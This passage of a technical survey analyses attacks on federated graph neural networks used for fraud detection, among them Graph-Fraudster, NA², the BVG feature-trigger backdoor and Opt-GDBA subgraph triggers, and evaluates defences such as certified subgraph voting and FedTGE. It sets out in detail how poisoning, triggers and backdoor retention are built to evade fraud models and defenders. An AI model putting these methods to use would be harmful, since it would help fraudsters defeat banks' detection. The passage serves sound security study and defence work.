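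Dividing a graph among companies makes poorly connected accounts more common. Cora, a graph of 2,708 research papers and the citations between them, has 5,429 edges. Each edge connects two papers, so a paper has four neighbours on average. If two participants each receive half of the edges, the average falls to two in each part, and some papers have no neighbours.

### How Graph-Fraudster picks an edge

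Chen and colleagues presented Graph-Fraudster in 2021 as the first attack on vertical federated GNNs. It is an evasion attack, in which the attacker tries to make the trained top model misclassify a chosen node. The attacker knows the top model's structure but not its parameters, and can query it for class probabilities.

He begins by estimating the other participants' embeddings with a generative regression network. This network takes his own embedding of a node, together with random noise, and outputs a guess at what the others sent. He joins the guess to his own embedding to form $h_{\text{fake}}$, submits it to the top model and compares the probabilities $\tilde{P}$ that come back with the probabilities $P$ for the real embeddings. Training minimises the difference over $N$ nodes and $C$ classes:

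$$\frac{1}{NC}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\big(\tilde{P}_{ij} - P_{ij}\big)^2.$$

The guesses don't necessarily resemble the real embeddings. In the experiments an embedding has 16 numbers, while the top model returns only seven probabilities for a paper in Cora, so many embeddings fit those probabilities equally well. A guess that fits may still be good enough for an attacker who only needs to reproduce the top model's behaviour.

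An ordinary participant could not carry out this step as described. The shop sends the bank only its own embeddings, but this step requires the top model to accept a complete vector from the attacker, including the other companies' parts. Training the network by backpropagation also requires the gradient of the top model's output with respect to its input, which the attacker isn't supposed to have. He could estimate it by submitting many slightly different vectors, though Chen and colleagues don't describe this. They concede that the attack needs frequent queries, which are expensive and easy to detect.

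The attacker next trains a surrogate with the same structure as the top model to return $P$ when it receives $h_{\text{fake}}$. He can compute gradients on the surrogate, and uses them to add noise to the embedding:

$$\bar{h} = h_{\text{fake}} + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{atk}}}{\partial h_{\text{fake}}}\right).$$

$L_{\text{atk}}$ is the surrogate's loss on the node's true label, so every number in the embedding moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases this loss. Most of the damage appears by $\epsilon = 0.002$. Larger values add little, probably because a single edge can't move the real embedding that far.

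Finally, he looks for the edge that brings his GNN's output closest to $\bar{h}_m$, his own part of the noisy embedding. For this he treats each entry of the adjacency matrix $A$, which is 1 for a connected pair of nodes and 0 otherwise, as a number that can change smoothly. For a target node $v_t$ he computes

$$g_{uv} = \frac{\partial}{\partial A_{uv}}\; \frac{1}{d}\,\big\lVert f(A, X, v_t) - \bar{h}_m \big\rVert^2,$$

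where $f$ is his GNN, $X$ holds the node features and $d$ is the length of his embedding. He makes the matrix of slopes symmetric and flips the entry with the most negative slope. This is right for a missing edge, since raising the entry from 0 to 1 should reduce the distance. If the pair is already connected, the printed rule deletes an edge that the slope says to strengthen, so anyone implementing it should treat existing edges separately.

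A company that controls its own software could skip the search and send $\bar{h}_m$ directly, so choosing an edge is mainly useful to an employee who can only enter false transactions.

### What one edge does

The attacker changes one edge for each node he targets. The table shows the accuracy of a federation with two participants that both use the GNN of Kipf and Welling. The second column gives the average number of neighbours in each participant's part of the graph.

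| Dataset | Neighbours | No attack | Random edge | NETTACK | Graph-Fraudster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2.0 | 0.719 | 0.663 | 0.541 | 0.435 |
| Cora_ML | 2.8 | 0.809 | 0.766 | 0.600 | 0.480 |
| Citeseer | 1.4 | 0.629 | 0.562 | 0.507 | 0.376 |
| Pubmed | 2.3 | 0.718 | 0.645 | 0.381 | 0.344 |
| Pol.Blogs | 13.7 | 0.923 | 0.835 | 0.775 | 0.713 |

NETTACK is an older attack on ordinary GNNs. In this test, the attacker trains a surrogate model on his own data and the returned probabilities, and NETTACK uses that surrogate without estimating anyone else's embeddings. Its results are therefore a better guide to what an ordinary participant could achieve, and the damage is serious. NETTACK does nearly as much damage as Graph-Fraudster on Pubmed, but almost eleven points less on Cora.

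Graph-Fraudster lowers accuracy by 21 points on Pol.Blogs, a graph of links between political blogs, and by 25 to 37 points on the four sparser graphs. Chen and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to the density of Pol.Blogs. However, adding a random edge lowers accuracy more on Pol.Blogs than on any other dataset, by nearly nine points. The random edges all lead to nodes that the model puts in a different class, and because Pol.Blogs has no node features, the model has only the connections to go by. A dense graph offers less protection if its node features are uninformative.

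Using a more robust GNN helped only a little. Robust GCN represents each node by a distribution instead of a fixed vector, which should partly reduce the effect of the perturbation. Its accuracy under attack was 0.454 on Cora and 0.529 on Cora_ML.

### Noise and truncation

Chen and colleagues tried two simple defences on the embeddings. One adds Laplace noise to make the other participants' embeddings harder to steal. The other keeps only the $k$ largest of the 16 numbers in each embedding, in the hope of discarding the attacker's changes.

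The noise gave limited protection, and almost none on Citeseer. Truncation worked better, but its effect varied erratically with $k$. On Cora, $k = 8$ worked best and $k = 12$ second best, while the values in between gave weaker results. The attacker's changes are spread over both large and small numbers, so discarding the small numbers removes only some of the changes. Both defences also lowered accuracy when there was no attack.

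Each participant applies these defences before uploading its embeddings, so a dishonest one can skip them. Honest participants could still protect their own embeddings by adding noise, but the server should do the truncation, because it can truncate every embedding it receives.

### Contribution and the number of participants

As the number of participants grows, each one's embeddings make up less of the top model's input. Chen and colleagues tested federations of two to six participants and found that Graph-Fraudster generally weakened as the number grew. On Pubmed, changing one edge had almost no effect with six participants.

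Citeseer was an exception, since the attack regained strength with six participants. To explain this, the team measured each participant's contribution,

$$C_i = \frac{\text{acc}_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \text{acc}_j},$$

where $\text{acc}_i$ is the accuracy of the top model when it receives only participant $i$'s embeddings. The features had been dealt out at random, and in the federation of six the attacker happened to contribute more. How far the top model relies on a participant therefore seems to matter more than how many participants there are. A bank whose fraud model depends mainly on the shop's data gains little safety from adding two minor partners.

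These tests probably overstate how much extra participants help. To avoid leaving too many nodes isolated, the team gave every participant all the edges and divided only the features. In a real federation, each company would have its own edges. With more companies, each company's part of the graph might be sparser, and a single invented edge would have more influence in the attacker's part.

### NA²: training the server to rely on the attacker

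Chen and colleagues, largely the same team, then proposed a neuron-based adversarial attack (NA²) that exploits a participant's contribution to the top model. The attacker first tampers with his training data so that the top model comes to depend on him, and then changes an edge.

He first lets the federation train normally for a number of epochs, because the neurons in his GNN have no stable role before that. Then he traces which neurons matter most for each training node $t$. Let $Z^l_{t,k}$ be the output of neuron $k$ in layer $l$. In the last layer he picks the neuron with the largest absolute output, and he works back from there:

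$$k^{l-1} = \arg\max_{k}\; \left| \frac{\partial Z^{l}_{t,k^l}}{\partial Z^{l-1}_{t,k}} \cdot Z^{l-1}_{t,k} \right|.$$

The slope shows how strongly an earlier neuron influences the chosen one, and the second factor shows how active that neuron is. The result is a path through the network, with one neuron per layer.

The attacker groups the training nodes by their true class and finds the most common path in each group. Nodes that follow a different path are candidates for tampering. The weights of the path's first neuron show which input features affect it most. The attacker picks the 1% to 10% of features with the largest weights and sets them to their maximum value in every candidate node.

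The attacker in effect writes the label into his own data. Suppose he runs the shop and raises the values of the same few fields for every account it knows to be fraudulent. The shop's embeddings then separate fraud from genuine business very clearly during training, and the bank's top model learns to give them more weight. In a test with two participants, the gap between the top model's weights for the attacker's embeddings and for the honest participant's grew from 0.094 to 0.156. The bank owns the top model, so it could watch for such a shift, although an honest company with good data would cause one too.

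This reliance also explains why the attacker needs only one query. His surrogate consists of his own GNN and a small classifier, and it receives none of the other participants' data. Normally it could imitate the top model only roughly. Once the top model depends mostly on him, his own data are enough to predict its output. He asks the server once for class probabilities and trains the surrogate to match them:

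$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{RC}\sum_{i=1}^{R}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\big(\tilde{S}(A, \tilde{X})_{ij} - p_{ij}\big)^2.$$

Here $\tilde{S}$ is the surrogate, $\tilde{X}$ the altered features, and $p_{ij}$ the server's predicted probability that node $i$ belongs to class $j$. The single request covers all $R$ nodes used to train the surrogate. A bank that limits how many accounts a partner can look up would catch it, but one that limits only the number of requests might not.

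Once the attacker has the surrogate, it can use any existing method to choose an edge. The table gives results for FGA, which picks the edge with the largest gradient. A control experiment raised the same number of randomly chosen features. The last column shows how the tampering affected main-task accuracy.

| Dataset | FGA alone | With random features | With NA² | Main-task accuracy, before → after |
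|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 17.2% | 23.2% | 52.4% | 78.3% → 74.2% |
| Cora_ML | 12.6% | 23.9% | 67.3% | 81.9% → 74.6% |
| Citeseer | 28.5% | 59.0% | 86.3% | 65.2% → 64.1% |
| Pubmed | 52.5% | 63.5% | 89.9% | 77.6% → 75.6% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 33.7% | 28.4% | 68.2% | not reported |

NA² raises the success rate from 17% to 52% on Cora and from 13% to 67% on Cora_ML. On Citeseer, random tampering achieves about half of the gain, so choosing features carefully matters less there. Accuracy on Cora_ML falls by seven points, which is enough for a bank to notice if it has an earlier model to compare. New nodes don't carry the attacker's marks, which may be why accuracy on them falls.

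The individual success rates may be unreliable. With SGC, a simplified GNN, the success rate on Cora_ML is 81% in the main test but 37% in a later test on 100 randomly chosen nodes. This difference is too large to be explained by the random choice of nodes.

Chen and colleagues also report correlations between the attacker's contribution and success on Cora of 0.91 with two participants, 0.87 with four and 0.47 with eight. Their contribution score exaggerates differences between participants. If two participants reach accuracies of 0.7 and 0.5 alone, the simple share used for Graph-Fraudster gives the first 58%, while the NA² score gives it 70%. A positive relationship is still plausible, because a larger contribution lets the attacker move the prediction further and makes the attacker's surrogate model more accurate.

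### The defences tested against NA²

According to the abstract, NA² works even against an adaptive defence, in which the defender knows the attack method. But the two defences in the experiments are general-purpose and make no use of how NA² works.

The first defense adds Laplace noise to the embeddings. On Cora, the lowest noise level cut the attack's success rate from 60% to 50% and left accuracy unchanged. More noise didn't lower the success rate further. At the highest level it was 56%, and accuracy had fallen from 76.7% to 70.8%. On Pubmed, the attack succeeded at least 85% of the time at every noise level.

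The second is FoolsGold, a defence for horizontal federations that looks for participants whose updates are unusually similar. It is suited to catching an attacker who controls many fake participants with a common aim. NA² has a single attacker, so there are no accomplices with similar updates to detect, and FoolsGold identified the attacker in only 9% of runs on average. FoolsGold needs the participants' gradients, which the server wouldn't normally have in a vertical federation, so the team gave the server access to them.

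The team reports that FoolsGold lowered the attack's success rate by an average of 9.29%, but the comparison seems to mix two attacks. The team describes the attack as NA² with SGA, another edge-picking method, but the undefended rates for two participants match those for FGA, exactly or to within a tenth of a point. SGA's undefended rates on Cora and Cora_ML were 45% and 39%, lower than the 50% and 61% listed with the defence.

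A defender who knew the method could look for its side effects. The tampering makes the attacker's embeddings unusually uniform within each class, and it gives them an advantage on training nodes that disappears on new ones. The bank could compare the shop's contribution on training nodes with its contribution on new nodes. Nobody appears to have tried this against NA².

### BVG

NA² computes a new edge for every target. BVG, the backdoor whose three-part objective appeared in the section on threat models, instead uses one trigger that works for any node. Yang and colleagues put it in the node's features and also in those of its neighbours:

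$$a(G_i, \delta) = \big(x_i + \delta^0,\; X_{1\text{-hop}} + \delta^1,\; X_{2\text{-hop}} + \delta^2\big).$$

The attacker adds $\delta^0$ to the node's own features, $\delta^1$ to those of its neighbours and $\delta^2$ to those of its neighbours' neighbours. The experiments use two-layer GNNs, which gather information from nodes up to two edges away, so all three parts affect the node's embedding. The attacker adds no nodes or edges.

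He develops the trigger while the federation trains. In each round he attaches the current version to the few nodes that he knows belong to the target class and sends their embeddings to the label holder. Their true label is already the one he wants, so the gradients that come back show how to make the top model more confident in it. He follows them back through his own GNN and adjusts the trigger:

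$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta_t - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L})\big).$$

$\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ cuts the trigger back whenever it exceeds the limit $\epsilon$. The attacker does not need to infer any labels. Four known nodes are enough, and one works well on Cora_ML and Pubmed.

With so few poisoned nodes among thousands, the top model easily forgets the trigger from one epoch to the next. The attacker can't query the top model during training to check, so he uses a procedure called backdoor retention, which estimates the backdoor's strength from his own embeddings and keeps only the updates that preserve it. He attaches the trigger to ten random nodes, scales each of their embeddings $H_i$ to length 1, and takes the squared length of the average:

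$$E = \Big\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \frac{H_i}{\lVert H_i \rVert} \Big\rVert^2.$$

This estimate, $E$, is 1 when all the embeddings point in the same direction and decreases as they diverge. If $E$ exceeds a threshold, the attacker accepts the latest update to his GNN and his trigger. Otherwise he goes back to the previous versions. This rule reduced the wide swings in success rate between epochs for all three types of GNN and nearly eliminated them for one.

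Backdoor retention may also make the attacker easier to detect. Each time he rejects an update, his embeddings for clean nodes should stay the same as in the previous epoch, while an honest participant's keep changing. If ten random nodes, regardless of class, produce nearly parallel embeddings once they carry the trigger, the bank could also search for such clusters among the embeddings it receives.

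The next table gives BVG's results with two participants and Kipf and Welling's GNN. The two right-hand columns compare main-task accuracy under BVG with the unattacked model's accuracy in the Graph-Fraudster experiments, which used a very similar set-up.

| Dataset | Success, trigger on the node only | Success, full trigger | Success of VILLAIN | Accuracy under BVG | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
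| Cora | 74.1% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 65.3% | 71.9% |
| Cora_ML | 58.3% | 100.0% | 97.3% | 76.5% | 80.9% |
| Pubmed | 80.1% | 100.0% | 95.0% | 71.3% | 71.8% |

On Cora_ML, extending the trigger to the neighbours raises the success rate by more than forty percentage points. This could be difficult in a payment graph, because the attacker would have to alter the records of every account within two steps of the one he wants to clear. If that account has paid a popular merchant, that could mean thousands of records.

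Yang and colleagues describe the effect on accuracy as minimal, but their main comparison includes only attacked models. The borrowed figures suggest a loss of about seven points on Cora, four on Cora_ML and almost none on Pubmed. Part of this loss may be due to differences in set-up.

Their claim that BVG is stealthier than VILLAIN also needs qualifying. BVG changes the embeddings much less, but the team ran VILLAIN with a trigger ten times its default strength. The size of BVG's own trigger is unclear. For Pubmed, the experimental settings give a limit of 0.08, but a comparison of value ranges lists the trigger at 0.01. Pubmed's real features span only 0.073, so a trigger of 0.08 would exceed that range, while one of 0.01 would be fairly inconspicuous.

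BVG held up well against defences. Adding noise to the returned gradients, or sending back only the largest ones, hardly affected it. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that it doesn't infer labels. The attacker still uses the gradients to build his trigger, but he takes only their signs and repeats the step many times, which may cancel much of the noise. Pruning suspicious neurons from the top model lowered accuracy without removing the backdoor. Adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings lowered both the attack's success rate and the model's accuracy. The tests didn't include a filter for unusual embeddings, such as the autoencoder that caught part of P-GAN's poison.

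### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Chen and Zhou (2025) object in *VGFL-SA* that labels are scarce in vertical graph learning and that Graph-Fraudster can't work without them. Graph-Fraudster's formula does use the target's true label, but in practice an attacker who can query the server could probably use the predicted label instead.

Their own attack needs neither labels nor queries and takes place before the participant starts training. It uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to give two altered versions of the same node similar embeddings and different nodes dissimilar ones. The attacker makes one version of the graph by changing edges, favoring well-connected nodes, and another by shuffling features between nodes. The attacker then passes both through the same GNN, computes the gradient of the contrastive loss with respect to each possible edge, flips the edges with the largest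 gradients, and trains on the resulting graph.

This attack is data poisoning because the top model learns from the altered graph. The attacker can lower the model's accuracy but can't choose which node it misclassifies or how. Chen and Zhou report that the attack did better on three datasets than other attacks that use no labels. Compared with attacks that do use labels, they describe it both as better "in many metrics" and as comparable with some methods in some metrics. The second description is safer to rely on.

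Graph-Fraudster, NA² and BVG all assume a single malicious participant. *Hide and Find* (2026) presents a distributed adversarial attack on federated graph learning.

### Labels and queries

The attacks ask for very different things, and a bank can withhold some of them.

| Attack | Labels the attacker needs | Answers he needs from the server | What could stop the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-Fraudster | The target's label, or perhaps a prediction of it | Class probabilities, for many complete vectors | The bank accepts only the shop's own embeddings. |
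| NA² | Those of the training nodes | Class probabilities for many nodes, in one request | The bank returns decisions without probabilities. |
| BVG | One to four nodes of the target class | The usual gradients during training | The shop doesn't know what the classes are. |
| VGFL-SA | None | None | The shop wants a particular result, not general damage. |

Zhao and colleagues argue that letting a passive participant see the top model's probabilities conflicts with the vertical setting, which would rule out Graph-Fraudster and NA². Their argument fits a bank that buys data and keeps the predictions to itself, but it fits less well where the participants share the finished service. Chen and colleagues illustrate Graph-Fraudster with a credit agency that serves several lenders, which might well return a score to each of them.

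This objection does not apply to BVG, which needs no predictions. Zhao and colleagues would also object to the assumption that the attacker has four labelled nodes, but the shop can get those from its chargebacks. However, none of the nine attacks they re-tested was designed for graphs, so the evidence for BVG's near-perfect success rates still comes from its designers' own experiments. VILLAIN's reported rates were almost as high, but they fell in the re-test.

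### From citations to payments

Cora, Cora_ML, Citeseer and Pubmed are citation graphs with between 2,700 and 20,000 nodes, and the task is to identify a paper's subject. The largest graph in these experiments, ogbn-arxiv, also consists of papers and has 169,343 nodes, far fewer than the millions of accounts at a large bank.

Payment graphs also differ from citation graphs in structure. Papers mostly cite others on the same subject, so a paper's neighbours reliably indicate its class and a false neighbour is very misleading. Fraudsters deal mainly with genuine customers, whom they steal from. A GNN trained on payments may learn to give neighbours less weight, which would make one invented edge less effective. It might also learn to rely on a few telling connections, and an attacker who knew which ones could do more damage with a single edge than in these experiments.

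The researchers also created their participants by randomly dividing the features of one dataset. Each participant has half of the words in every paper, and the two halves carry much the same information. The bank and the shop, by contrast, know different things about a customer. If the shop invents a connection that makes a fraudster look respectable, the bank's records may contradict it, or they may contain nothing relevant, in which case the top model has only the shop's data to rely on.

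## Backdoors in horizontal federated graph learning and a defence with a proof

Participants in a horizontal federation often classify whole graphs instead of single nodes. Each company might build one graph per customer, with accounts as nodes and payments as edges, and label it suspicious or genuine. The GNN pools the node embeddings, for example by adding them up, into one embedding for the graph and assigns the graph a label.

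A malicious participant can freely relabel his own graphs, but placing the trigger is harder. BVG hides its trigger in node features, while the attacks on whole graphs use a small subgraph, such as four accounts that all pay each other. The attacker has to decide where in each graph to put this subgraph.

### Random triggers

A patch in the top left corner of an image covers the same pixels in every image of that size. Graphs have no equivalent fixed position, because their nodes are numbered arbitrarily and one customer's graph may have ten nodes while another's has a thousand. Yang and colleagues, who designed Opt-GDBA, add that the most important nodes can be in very different places even in graphs of the same class.

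Position matters even more when several participants share the attack. On images, four malicious participants can each train with a quarter of a square patch, and the attacker joins the quarters afterwards. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried this on graphs in *More is Better (Mostly)*. Dividing a finished graph into suitable pieces is computationally hard, so they generated the pieces first and combined them into the full trigger.

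Each piece is a random graph in which any two nodes are connected with probability 0.8. The malicious participant poisons 20% of his training graphs. In each, he picks nodes at random, replaces the connections between them with those of the piece, and gives the graph the target label. For comparison, Xu and colleagues also ran an attack in which a single participant inserts the full trigger.

With five participants, the split trigger did better in almost all cases. On a molecular dataset, its success rate was 17.5 points higher with two malicious participants and 20.7 points higher with three. But the split attack had two or three participants poisoning data while the other had one, so these figures don't isolate the effect of splitting.

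Xu and colleagues also found that when one participant trained with the full trigger, a single piece often worked about as well as the whole. A single piece works much less well on images. They explain that the pieces of an image patch lie within three pixels of each other, so the model learns them as one pattern, but the pieces of a graph trigger are scattered, so the model learns each separately. A defender who searches only for the complete trigger could therefore miss a graph that contains a working piece.

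The attack was weak in a larger federation. With 20 malicious participants out of 100, the split trigger succeeded 20.5% of the time on GraphSAGE, and 8.0% and under 2% of the time on the other two types of GNN tested. Xu and colleagues call the GraphSAGE result effective, but the dataset has ten classes, so random guessing would give 10%.

In the smaller federations, accuracy on clean graphs usually fell by about two points, and by 5.8 at most. FoolsGold, the defence that looks for participants with similar updates, did not stop either attack.

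### How Opt-GDBA designs a trigger

Yang and colleagues blame the weak results on randomness. In Opt-GDBA, each malicious participant trains a generator that designs a trigger for each graph. Opt-GDBA has no discriminator, so it isn't a GAN.

The generator first scores the nodes. One small network computes scores $e$ from the connections $A$, another computes scores $n$ from the node features $X$, and the generator multiplies them:

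$$s = e \odot n, \qquad e = \text{EdgeView}(A), \quad n = \text{NodeView}(X).$$

All the scores lie between 0 and 1, so a node needs a high value in both to rank near the top.

The generator then selects the trigger's location. A simple version takes a fixed number of top-scoring nodes, four by default. A more flexible version clusters the nodes by score and takes the cluster with the highest average, up to five nodes, so the size of the trigger can vary with the graph.

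Two more networks generate the trigger. They output new features for the chosen nodes and a number for each possible connection between those nodes. A connection is included if its number is at least 0.5. The generator also uses the participant's index, so that different malicious participants produce different triggers.

In each round, the participant adds triggers to half of his graphs, relabels them, and trains his copy of the model on them and on his clean graphs. He then adjusts the generator's parameters $\omega$ so that the model recognises the triggers more easily:

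$$\omega = \arg\min_{\omega} L(\tilde{\mathcal{G}}_B; \theta_B).$$

Here $\tilde{\mathcal{G}}_B$ is the set of triggered graphs with their false label, and $\theta_B$ denotes the parameters of the attacker's model. The attacker adapts the triggers to the model while it learns them.

Both the location and the design matter. On a dataset of Bitcoin transactions, the version with four nodes succeeded 99% of the time. The rate fell to 81% when the location was random, 77% when the design was random and 63% when both were.

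### Results on six datasets

By default, 8 of the 40 participants were malicious, and the server selected half of all participants in each round. At test time, every attack inserted a complete subgraph, in which all the chosen nodes are connected to each other. The table gives the attack success rates, using the flexible version of Opt-GDBA.

| Dataset | Shared random trigger | Separate random triggers | Separate triggers, combined at full size | Opt-GDBA | Main-task accuracy, before → after Opt-GDBA |
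|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BITCOIN (transactions) | 57% | 63% | 85% | 99% | 73% → 72% |
| MUTAG (molecules) | 48% | 52% | 61% | 95% | 74% → 72% |
| PROTEINS | 33% | 51% | 69% | 90% | 73% → 72% |
| DD (proteins) | 33% | 40% | 58% | 86% | 73% → 72% |
| COLLAB (research collaborations) | 37% | 54% | 68% | 86% | 75% → 73% |
| RDT-M5K (online discussions) | 40% | 57% | 69% | 90% | 53% → 52% |

The abstract claims more than 90% on almost all datasets. In the table, four of the six reach at least 90% and the other two reach 86%.

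The two versions of Opt-GDBA beat separate random triggers by 30 to 46 points. However, this comparison weakens the attack of Xu and colleagues, who combined all the pieces into one large trigger at test time. Against their original method, shown in the fourth column, the flexible version's lead falls to between 14 and 34 points. The large trigger changes the graphs more, though, so it should be easier to notice.

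The success rates also need a baseline. In BITCOIN the target label means "licit", so the attack makes illicit transactions pass as licit. Even without a trigger, a model with 73% accuracy labels roughly 27% of illicit transactions licit, if it errs equally often on both classes. Yang and colleagues write that they used all test graphs for the backdoor tests. If that included the licit half, a model that ignored the trigger would score about 50%. Opt-GDBA clearly exceeds both baselines, but a shared random trigger that scored 33% on PROTEINS or DD may have had almost no effect.

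In the main tests, 10% to 30% of participants are malicious. An appendix tests a single malicious participant who poisons only 10% of his graphs, and the flexible version of the attack still succeeded 67% to 78% of the time. This test is more relevant to a consortium because the attack requires no collusion.

It is less clear how the attacker would use the backdoor. Participants in a horizontal federation each run their own copy of the model, so a company gains little by fooling its own. To fool the bank's copy, the company has to get the trigger into a graph that the bank builds from its own records. A fraudster can make payments between accounts he controls, but Opt-GDBA is designed to connect the most important nodes in the graph, and some of those may be accounts he doesn't control.

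### Attempts to remove or detect the backdoor

Yang and colleagues first tried to remove the backdoor by training the finished model for 200 more rounds on clean graphs. With triggers of four nodes and 20% malicious participants, this never lowered the attack's success rate by more than four percentage points. The extra training worked better against larger triggers. With five nodes and 30% malicious participants, the success rate fell from above 90% on every dataset to between 60% and 77%.

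Pruning, which removes part of the network, did more harm than good. On BITCOIN, in a test with a weaker attack, removing 20% of the network cut the attack's success rate from 90% to 73% and the model's accuracy from 72% to 57%. Distillation, which trains a model to imitate another, left the attack's success rate at 87%.

Yang and colleagues compared triggered graphs with their clean originals to argue that detection would fail. The two similarity measures lay between 0.80 and 1.00 on five datasets, and between 0.52 and 0.80 on BITCOIN, which they attribute to how few connections those graphs have. But a bank couldn't run this test, because it doesn't have the clean original of a graph that an attacker has altered. High similarity also doesn't rule out detecting the attack by looking for an unusual cluster of payments or by examining the participants' updates.

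### A majority vote over subgraphs

Adaptive attacks often break defences supported only by experiments, so Yang and colleagues also designed a defence with a proof. It operates at prediction time on a model that may contain a backdoor.

The defender divides each graph into $T$ subgraphs with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns any text into a number that looks random. The defender hashes each node's index and divides the result by $T$, and the remainder determines which subgraph gets the node's features. The defender assigns edges the same way, hashing the indices of both ends together. Every subgraph keeps all the nodes, but the defender sets features assigned to other subgraphs to zero and omits edges assigned to them, so no feature or edge appears in two subgraphs.

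The model classifies each subgraph separately, and the class with the most votes wins. In a tie, the class with the lower number wins.

An attacker who adds or deletes one edge changes one subgraph, so he can switch at most one vote. The same is true if he rewrites all the features of one node. Each switched vote can reduce the winner's lead by two, because the winner loses a vote and the runner-up gains it. Let $T_y$ be the number of votes for the winning class $y$ and $T_z$ the number for the runner-up $z$. The first theorem guarantees the same answer after any $m$ changes, provided that

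$$m \le m^* = \left\lfloor \frac{T_y - T_z + \mathbb{1}(y < z) - 1}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

The term $\mathbb{1}(y<z)$ is 1 if the winner has the lower class number, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the bank divides a customer's graph into 29 subgraphs, which give 20 votes for "suspicious" and nine for "genuine". The formula gives $m^* = 5$ whichever class has the lower index. If five votes switch, "suspicious" still wins by 15 to 14, but if a sixth switches, "genuine" wins by the same margin.

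Six changes won't necessarily switch six votes, since some may not affect the model's output. The second theorem shows only that for any $m$ above $m^*$ the answer would change for some model, so nobody can prove a larger limit from the vote counts alone.

A trigger with only four nodes can exceed five changes. If the nodes are all connected to each other, the trigger can add six edges and change the features of all four nodes, for a total of ten changes. With 30 subgraphs and two classes, the winning class needs 25 or 26 votes to guarantee protection against this trigger, depending on the tie rule.

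The theorem holds no matter how many participants are malicious or how they poisoned the training, but it doesn't guarantee that the original answer was right. Malicious participants can still make the model less accurate on clean subgraphs, which would narrow the margins.

The division also has to stay the same when the graph changes. If the bank numbers accounts by their position in a list, one new account near the top could renumber every account below it and move their edges into different subgraphs. Hashing permanent account numbers would avoid this.

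### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy at size $m$ is the share of clean test graphs that the vote classifies correctly and for which $m^*$ is at least $m$. On BITCOIN at size 13, Yang and colleagues report 44% with 30 subgraphs and 58% with 50, against an ordinary accuracy of 73%. The largest size they could certify for any graph was 13 with 30 subgraphs and 23 with 50. At size 20, they report certified accuracy close to ordinary accuracy in some cases and moderately below it in others.

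Thirteen changes is a lot for BITCOIN, whose graphs average only 14 edges. But a model that labels every graph licit would do better than the 44%. All 30 votes would be for licit, so no trigger of size 13 could change the answer, and the model would be certifiably correct on about half of the test graphs, because half of them are licit. Even the 58% is only slightly better than this.

This is a practical problem for sparse graphs. An average BITCOIN graph has about 15 nodes and 14 edges, so at most 29 of 50 subgraphs can receive any features or edges. The other 21 or more have neither, and the model has to give all of them the same answer. A bank that uses this defence should therefore check certified accuracy for fraudulent graphs separately.

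Dividing the graph can also remove the evidence the bank needs, and better training may not fix this. If five accounts in a fraud ring all pay each other, the hash that breaks up a trigger scatters their ten payments over as many as ten subgraphs, and possibly none of them shows the ring.

Yang and colleagues tried to improve the votes by having honest participants train on subgraphs of their own graphs. This raised certified accuracy on the smaller, sparser datasets, including BITCOIN, but lowered it on DD, COLLAB and RDT-M5K.

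### "Certified backdoor accuracy 0"

Yang and colleagues also applied the vote to graphs on which Opt-GDBA had succeeded. None of these graphs still received the target label in any dataset or setting, which they report as a certified backdoor accuracy of 0. The vote restored the correct label for at least 92% of the triggered graphs that the model had classified correctly without the trigger.

"Certified" means much less here than in the first theorem. The third theorem only states when the target class wins the vote on a given triggered graph. The vote is deterministic, so the same graph always gets the same answer, but this guarantees nothing about a different trigger. The zero shows that the vote stopped the triggers from Opt-GDBA's generator, which was trained on whole graphs. An attacker who knew the hash rule could train on subgraphs and choose edges that fall into many of them.

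The preprint's abstract includes the conclusion that the defence can "fully mitigate the attack", but the abstract of the published version, by Yang and colleagues, does not.

### FedTGE

The vote classifies whole graphs. If the companies want to classify individual accounts, they need another defence. Wan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Backdoor Defense Against Federated Graph Learning*, present FedTGE, which tries to exclude malicious participants during training. It uses a quantity called energy, which for a node $v$ is

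$$E(v) = -\log \sum_{y} \exp\big(f(v)[y]\big),$$

where $f(v)[y]$ is the model's raw score for class $y$. The energy is low when at least one score is high, and FedTGE treats low energy as a sign that a node fits the data.

Each participant first trains as usual. It then makes copies of its nodes with changed edges and features, and trains the model to give the real nodes low energy and the altered copies high energy. The participant sends its nodes' energies to the server along with the model.

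The server clusters participants by energy and discards those with unusually high energy. It links the remaining participants whose energies are similar and gives more weight in the average to those with many links and low energy.

Wan and colleagues tested FedTGE against triggers of up to four nodes, some random and some with a designed structure such as a star or a ring. The table below gives results for random triggers, with the data divided at random among the participants. The team reports how often the backdoor failed, so the success rates in the table are 100% minus those figures.

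| Dataset | No defence, 30% malicious | FedTGE, 10% malicious | FedTGE, 30% malicious | FedTGE, 50% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (citations) | 80.5% | 16.0% | 29.5% | 26.2% |
| PubMed (citations) | 95.7% | 53.8% | 42.8% | 46.4% |
| Coauthor-CS (joint authors) | 79.5% | 59.6% | 29.6% | 19.4% |
| Coauthor-Physics (joint authors) | 83.6% | 42.9% | 43.0% | 37.5% |
| Amazon Photo (products bought together) | 94.7% | 1.6% | 2.1% | 7.4% |

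With 30% malicious participants, the defence kept main-task accuracy within one percentage point of its undefended level. It nearly eliminated the backdoor on Amazon Photo, but the trigger still worked about 40% of the time on PubMed and Coauthor-Physics.

FedTGE works better than most defences when 50% of participants are malicious, probably because it uses energy levels as well as cluster sizes. The attack on Coauthor-CS succeeds three times as often with 10% malicious participants as with 50%, which is harder to explain. A bank that expects one dishonest partner shouldn't assume that a defence will work at least as well against one attacker as it does against many.

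A more basic weakness is that participants compute their own energies. A company that runs its own software could skip the extra training step and send energies that look like everyone else's. FedTGE is better suited to cases where an outsider has corrupted an honest participant's data. Wan and colleagues also acknowledge that it can't remove a backdoor already in the model.

### A later re-test and newer defences

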